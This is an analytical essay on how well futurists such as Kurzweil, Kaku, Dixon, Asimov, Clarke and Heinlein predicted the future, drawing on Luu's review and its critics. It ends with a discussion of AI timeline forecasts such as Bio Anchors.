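Kurzweil defended a similar prediction for 2009 by pointing to translation apps that appeared late that year, though he accepted that people could dispute how commonly they were used. In a 2020 comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader judged that translation apps had become usable in ordinary conversation only within the previous few years. By 2026, live speech translation was an ordinary smartphone feature. Kurzweil foresaw the technology but expected it at least a decade too early. The same reader thought Kurzweil's software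 predictions had generally held up better than those about hardware and biology. For example, Kurzweil had expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon by 2019, but they were nowhere near doing so.

Kurzweil was much further off about dictation. He founded a company in 1982 to build a voice-activated typewriter and expected one by 1985. Luu thought speech recognition became accurate enough for practical dictation only around 2013, almost 30 years later than Kurzweil expected, and even then with major corrections.

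Kurzweil also keeps pushing back some of his dates. In 2001, he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year. By 2016, he had moved the date to 2029. Calling this prediction merely late would be too generous, since he pushed it back 18 years in the span of 15.

Kurzweil thinks small delays shouldn't count against him. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass as human in conversation. Kurzweil argued that if this happened in 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair defence of his general outlook, but a delay of a few years could still bankrupt someone who had planned a business around his dates.

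Graders could give partial credit to predictions that come true late, but they would need to decide in advance how late is acceptable. Many technological predictions stay true once they come true, so a futurist's score will tend to rise the longer graders wait. Kaku would probably gain less than Kurzweil from such credit. Some of his failed predictions, such as that commodity prices would fall, were wrong about the direction of change as well as the date.

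### Did Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein do better?

When Arb Research graded predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, the three scored much higher than the futurists in Luu's review. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, summed up Arb's verdict as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky's hit rates in *The track record of futurists seems fine* leave out the predictions that Arb graded as ambiguous or near misses. The last column below counts those predictions as wrong.

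| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate with the middle group counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% (23 of 66) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% (129 of 325) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% (19 of 67) |

The last column is a lower bound if Arb's "correct" marks stand, because Luu would count only the near misses as wrong. But Luu also rejected some of those marks. One was for a passage consisting mostly of questions about how computers might affect professional sports, and he didn't consider the passage a prediction.

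Luu would have to overturn about 16 of Asimov's 23 hits, 97 of Clarke's 129 and 12 of Heinlein's 19 to bring these writers down to Dixon's level, even if every overturned hit became a miss. He accepted that all three would still score significantly higher than his futurists after he counted near misses as wrong, but he didn't regrade the full set.

The writers had one major advantage because most of their predictions had no clear date. For these, Arb usually used the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. An undated prediction can't fail by coming true a few years late, whereas many of Kurzweil's, Dixon's and Kaku's could. But Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, further than most of those Luu graded.

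Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. On the difficult ones, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Leaving out one ambiguous case, Heinlein's hit rate was 6%, the same as Kaku's with full credit for his best prediction. Some of Heinlein's successes were very easy, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. Luu similarly found that Kurzweil's hits tended to be dull, such as his prediction that there would be no global economic collapse.

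Other graders might not agree with Arb's marks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI language models find and score predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of these matched predictions that Arb had scored, and seven of the ten received the same score. But the models generally scored more harshly than Arb, and Spicer adjusted their instructions to bring their scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One model, GPT-4o, found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article.

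None of these studies compares a futurist's predictions with what other informed people expected at the time. Open Philanthropy raised this problem in its discussion of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Judges found about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate, but nobody had asked experts in the 1960s how likely they thought the same developments were. Luu's review also lacks forecasts by other people in 1997 for the events Kaku described, so Kaku's low score can't show whether he was worse than his contemporaries or had chosen harder things to predict.

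## Why did Luu think the futurists failed, and what did readers answer?

Luu thought the futurists failed mainly because they applied a few big ideas to every subject but knew little about the subjects themselves. He called this a "cocktail party" level of understanding, which means knowing a field's buzzwords but not how it works. A futurist could go wrong even when the big idea was correct. Dixon, for example, was roughly right that telephone lines would keep getting cheaper, but he concluded that households would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly but didn't see that they would leave people with little use for extra lines at home.

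According to Luu, Kaku's big ideas were "quantum" technology, computers and biotechnology, and Kaku expected exponential progress in all three. Luu considered this "panacea thinking", which means treating one technology as able to solve almost any problem. He credits the term to Waleed Khan. Many problems aren't caused by a lack of computing power. For instance, the American housing crash of 2008 left builders short of workers for about a decade, and faster computers could not have prevented or fixed the shortage.

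Most of the futurists also saw only the benefits of new technology, but pessimism didn't help either. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

Luu thought the futurists rarely improved because they didn't study their misses. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right can still advertise 20 successes, and few readers will look up the other 480.

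### Kaku's chip forecast

Unlike most of the other futurists, Kaku took seriously the possibility that Moore's law would run into trouble, and Luu gave him credit for that. But Kaku then predicted a fixed sequence of events, in which X-rays or electron beams would replace ultraviolet light in chipmaking and new kinds of computer would then replace silicon around 2020. He underestimated how long chipmakers would keep using ultraviolet light and wrongly assumed that a successor to silicon would be ready in time.

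A forecast that depends on several steps is less likely to come true than any one of them. If four independent steps each have a 70% chance of happening on time, the chance that all four do is 24%. Kaku wrote as if the whole sequence were nearly certain.

Luu wrote that a sound forecast of chip performance made in 2000 would have given a range of outcomes, with much of the weight on far slower gains and some on inventions that might keep the old pace going. To make it, a forecaster would have had to read the chip industry's roadmaps, understand why companies had recently beaten them, and judge several unproven processor designs. Luu admitted that this would be painstaking work for an outsider. But he thought a few minutes with an expert, or even an undergraduate in the field, would have shown any futurist how uncertain future performance was.

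Kaku did talk to experts, and at least one of them encouraged his confidence. In an extract from *Physics of the Future*, which Salon published as *What happens when computers stop shrinking?* (2011), Kaku recalled visiting Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the Xerox PARC laboratory, almost twenty years earlier. Weiser predicted that chips would become so cheap that people would put them in clothes, furniture and walls. Asked why he was so sure, Weiser said computer power was growing exponentially, with no end in sight. Many lithography specialists had likewise expected X-rays to replace ultraviolet light. So Kaku sometimes erred by repeating experts' expectations without asking how often such expectations had been wrong, rather than by knowing less than the experts.

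Luu was unfair to Kaku on one point. He wrote that Kaku expected microprocessors to become obsolete because they weren't "quantum", and fibre optics to survive because lasers were. But in the line Luu quoted from *Visions*, Kaku's reason is that quantum effects would dominate in very small components. Kaku explained in the Salon extract that electrons leak out of wires and layers only a few atoms thick. This is a real obstacle for chip designers, although it didn't end silicon when he predicted.

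### How the better predictors worked

The predictors Luu admired, apart from Caplan, wrote about industries they worked in. Yegge had worked at Amazon and read widely about software, and he wrote down trends that seemed to be growing. He described his 2004 list as a mental exercise and wasn't trying especially hard to be accurate. When Luu later graded the list and readers discussed the result, Yegge said they had been too generous to him.

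Bill Gates and his colleague Nathan Myhrvold wrote down their expectations in internal Microsoft memos, which became public through the legal case against the company. Luu was impressed by how specific the memos were. Microsoft's leaders expected the web browser to become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and to matter more than any operating system unless Microsoft prevented it. They also criticized themselves for earlier mistakes, such as not foreseeing that a lack of backward compatibility would make the operating system OS/2 fail.

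Luu illustrated Gates's attention to detail with a story by the programmer Joel Spolsky. Gates had written notes on every page of a specification he had received about a day earlier. He then asked whether the date functions in Microsoft's Basic programming language worked the same way as Excel's, which they did except for two months in 1900.

Caplan's bets against unrealistic claims required less specialist knowledge. Luu thought such bets helped expose bad predictions, but pointed out that they can't produce a picture of the future. Someone who only takes safe bets will never predict a big change until it is very likely.

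Luu found support for his diagnosis in Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, which also reports that people who explain everything with one or two big ideas forecast badly. Tetlock's best forecasters were comfortable with numbers, thought in probabilities and used different tools for different questions. But they mostly answered narrow questions outside their own fields, whereas Yegge and Gates described the general future of an industry they knew well. Luu argued that both groups were willing to study the details.

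The two accounts are harder to reconcile on long-range forecasts. In Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance by five years out, so expertise alone didn't make them accurate. Luu suggested that his predictors could predict further ahead because they were judging whether a trend would continue, which is easier than foreseeing an event such as the Arab Spring. That is plausible, but Kaku, Dixon and Kurzweil were also mostly predicting whether trends would continue, and they did badly.

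### Did knowledge make the difference?

The comparison between the two groups is weak evidence about causes because Luu chose the successful predictors from memory, and people more easily remember forecasts that came true, such as a memo that foresaw the importance of the web. Luu answered that Yegge had stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, and that some of Yegge's predictions had come true for the reasons he gave. This makes luck a less likely explanation for Yegge's record, but it doesn't show how many equally knowledgeable people were wrong.

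Luu's essay contains several examples of such people. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant market share, even though his information was as good as his colleagues' had been a decade earlier. The leaders of Novell, IBM and Sun also knew the computer industry from the inside, but Luu thought they understood its future much less well than Microsoft did. If he had graded all of these executives together, expertise would have seemed less helpful for making predictions.

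O'Neill is another difficult case for the theory. The historian McCray (2013), in *A Boring Future*, found O'Neill's vision of space colonies far more credible than Kaku's predictions because O'Neill had made detailed calculations and designs, and had won grants to build a mass driver, a device for launching cargo electromagnetically. Yet every O'Neill prediction that Luu could check was false. O'Neill understood how a space colony might work, but he couldn't tell from that whether anyone would pay for one.

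Yegge's predictions also looked much less far ahead than Kaku's. Luu replied that futurists' shorter-range predictions also came true much less than half the time. This answers the objection well for Dixon, but Kaku made few short-range predictions that Luu could grade.

Despite the contrast between the groups, the evidence supports only the conclusion that ignorance of a subject makes a detailed forecast likely to fail, while knowledge gives the forecaster a chance of success but no guarantee. Luu said much the same at the end of his essay, where he called his findings a kind of negative result and warned that copying good forecasters' techniques doesn't make an analysis good.

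### Did Kaku learn from his misses?

Kaku's later forecasts are a useful check because Luu based his diagnosis on *Visions* alone. Kaku has returned to the penny chip many times. Wells reported that in 2010, the year *Visions* had given for the penny chip, Kaku told an Australian retailers' conference that "a chip in 2020 will cost a penny", ten times the price he had originally given for 2020. In the TechNewsWorld talk the following year, he said the penny chip was twenty years away. Centives' *The Present And Future Of Computers* (2013) summarized an interview in which the date was 2020 again.

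| Year of forecast | Price of a chip | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 cent | 2010 |
| 1997 | 0.1 cent | 2020 |
| 2010 | 1 cent | 2020 |
| 2011 | 1 cent | About 2031 |
| 2013 | About 1 cent | 2020 |

In an undated video for Big Think, Kaku said only that a chip would "eventually" cost a penny. In these accounts, he never mentions that an earlier date had passed or explains why he had changed the price.

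At the 2010 conference, he also said that computers might be 1,000 times more powerful by 2020. That would require their power to double every year, but in Kaku's own version of Moore's law it doubles every 18 months.

Kaku's account of silicon did improve. In *Visions*, he had put the limit of ultraviolet printing at 100 nanometres, but the Salon extract gives ultraviolet light a wavelength as short as 10 nanometres. He also became less certain about what would follow, saying that Moore's law would "gradually cease to hold true" around 2020 or soon after, and that Silicon Valley might decline unless someone found a replacement. He told Leonard (2011), in *Michio Kaku looks to the physics of the future*, that heat build-up was a second reason for the slowdown, alongside quantum leakage. By then, heat had already stopped designers from making processors much faster simply by shrinking their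 transistors.

But Kaku changed the physical limit by a factor of ten and kept almost the same date, which suggests that he hadn't calculated the date from the limit. He also still assumed that the wavelength of light sets the size of the smallest transistor, now with a wavelength of 10 nanometres, although chipmakers had already shown that light can print features much smaller than its wavelength.

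Kaku also remained enthusiastic about computers as a cure for other problems. McCray reports that in a 2013 New York Times article, Kaku predicted that capitalism would be "perfected" because everyone would know everything about each product, service and customer. Better information can make markets more efficient, but it doesn't remove monopolies or pollution.

The clearest support for Luu's diagnosis is Kaku's book *Quantum Supremacy* (2023), published eight months after Luu's essay. In *Book Review*, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson called it "the worst book about quantum computing" he had ever encountered. Kaku wrote that quantum computers can solve problems that ordinary computers could not, even with infinite time. Aaronson pointed out that an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, although it may need exponentially longer. Kaku also wrote that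 a quantum computer finds the way through a maze by analysing every path at once. Kaku left out the central difficulty, which is that measuring the computer gives only one random outcome, so a useful quantum algorithm has to make the right outcome likely.

Kaku made a similar mistake about ordinary computers. He wrote that the time they need to factor a number *N* grows like *e*<sup>*N*</sup>. Even the simplest method, trying possible divisors one by one, takes only about √*N* steps. Aaronson thought Kaku had confused *N* with the number of digits in *N*.

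According to Aaronson, most of the book is about subjects like cancer, ageing, climate change and the origin of life, and each chapter ends with speculation about how quantum computers will transform them. He found some of this plausible, especially using quantum computers to simulate chemistry, but said Kaku gave readers no way to tell the plausible uses from the wishful ones. The acknowledgments name no living quantum computing researcher. Kaku had defended *Visions* by citing his interviews with scientists, so he seems to have become less careful about consulting specialists.

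The review shows panacea thinking and a weak grasp of the subject in a book that Luu hadn't read when he described those faults. It doesn't show that Kaku's forecasts about quantum computing will fail, since most are still open. While promoting the book, Kaku told an interviewer that a chatbot "simply rearranges whatever is on the internet already", as Fortune (2023) reported, and turned to the coming quantum revolution instead. That description looks less accurate now than it did then. Kaku was still giving interviews about quantum computing in May 2026, according to *KAKU ON DOAC* (2026), a post on his website.

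### What Luu thought this meant for AI forecasts

In an appendix, Luu applied his conclusions to current AI forecasts and to Karnofsky's defence of them. Karnofsky had argued in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that past futurists did reasonably well and that today's AI forecasts are more careful. He pointed to surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, to reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours, and to their authors' training in judging their own uncertainty.

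Luu rejected the first half of this argument because he thought Karnofsky had "rounded up" the evidence, or read it more favourably than it deserved. He had made the same complaint about Kurzweil. In 2001, life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, but Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year every year. Luu thought Karnofsky similarly rounded up by leaving out near misses and treating shares of votes as shares of predictions. The errors mostly favoured Karnofsky's conclusion, but he published his method, linked to the data, and described Heinlein's record as really bad.

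Luu also doubted that current forecasts are much better. He argued that stating probabilities helps only if they come from an understanding of the subject. Otherwise, he wrote, forecasters are "cosplaying what a rigorous analysis looks like".

Karnofsky argued in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that even if current AI forecasts are no better than Asimov's or Heinlein's, people should still take seriously the possibility that this is the most important century in history. Luu didn't address this fallback argument. A low chance of an enormous change can justify preparing for it, but futurists' accuracy about videophones and space travel doesn't show how likely that change is. The argument therefore still needs separate evidence about AI.

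### Bio Anchors and the 34% error

Luu's main example of a current forecast was Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. It estimates when someone will be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its estimates of the computation required range from the amount a human brain performs in a lifetime to the amount performed over the whole of evolution. Karnofsky summarized the result as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

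Luu objected that the result depends heavily on how much computation a dollar will buy in the future. The report projected that this amount would grow about a millionfold, or six orders of magnitude, and treated four orders of magnitude as conservative. Luu saw no good reason for either number and noted that Cotra wasn't a chip specialist. He drew on a critique by the blogger nostalgebraist. In the corrected version of Luu's essay, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is 34% if computers stop improving after 2025 and 88% if computation becomes free and unlimited. He argued that such an uncertain input can't support a confident forecast, and that an honest guess would be better than a complicated model built around a guess.

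In the original version, Luu wrote that the chance rose from 34% to 52% if computers became only six times more powerful. A commenter on LessWrong, who disclosed being married to Cotra, found that Luu had misunderstood nostalgebraist's figures. The 34% was for no improvement, while the 52% was for a 144-fold improvement followed by a further sixfold one, or 864-fold in total.

This makes the model look much less erratic. An 864-fold increase in computation, about three orders of magnitude, adds 18 percentage points. Another four orders of magnitude add 26 points, raising the chance from 52% to 78%. In both cases, each tenfold increase adds roughly six points, so a sixfold increase alone would add only about five.

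Another reader passed the correction on through Twitter, and Luu changed the essay, crediting a reader called ESRogs. He called the error fairly major but said it didn't affect his conclusion, because he had picked the example from many. His remaining point is valid but less dramatic. Expecting only an 864-fold improvement would reduce the forecast for 2100 from about 80% to 52%, a large difference for an assumption nobody can check yet.

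The LessWrong commenter thought Luu still exaggerated the importance of hardware. Physics limits how good computers can become, and ordinary technological progress makes very low estimates unlikely. Changing the hardware assumption also has much less effect on the forecast for the next 10 or 20 years, which matters more to people deciding what to do now. The commenter saw more uncertainty in how much computation the training will take, which Bio Anchors spreads over about 20 orders of magnitude. The 34% figure supports this view, since more than a third of the probability remains even if hardware never improves. Bio Anchors' wide spread of estimates also at least has the form that Luu recommended for a chip forecast in 2000.

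### Should old failures count against new forecasts?

Some readers agreed with Luu's broader warning. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that successful people are often confident because of a lucky early prediction, and that longtermist forecasts are far less certain than their supporters suggest.

Another commenter there defended putting probabilities on poorly understood questions. Luu had written that, for people without deep knowledge, stating uncertainty mainly helps them notice when they are guessing. The commenter replied that a forecaster can do better by spreading probability as evenly as the known facts allow. Tetlock's finding that experts do little better than chance over long periods could even mean that this strategy is hard to beat. But the forecaster has to list the possibilities sensibly, which is difficult without knowing the subject.

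A third commenter, who hadn't read Luu's essay, argued that the record of past futurists should barely change anyone's opinion of a careful analysis such as Bio Anchors. Even if most old predictions were terrible, the commenter said, a reader with enough relevant knowledge might still be able to judge whether a new one is reasonable. A LessWrong reader similarly thought it unproductive for Luu to reject forecasts because of other people's records without giving his own view of the subject.

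Kaku's mistake about chip prices doesn't make an argument about AI wrong. But Kaku also gave reasons for thinking his forecasts were better founded than earlier ones, and those reasons persuaded him and many of his readers. The past record is a reason to distrust such confidence, especially when a forecast depends on a trend its author hasn't studied closely. But the record can't replace examining the forecast itself, and Luu's mistake about the 34% shows how easily a critic can get that examination wrong.
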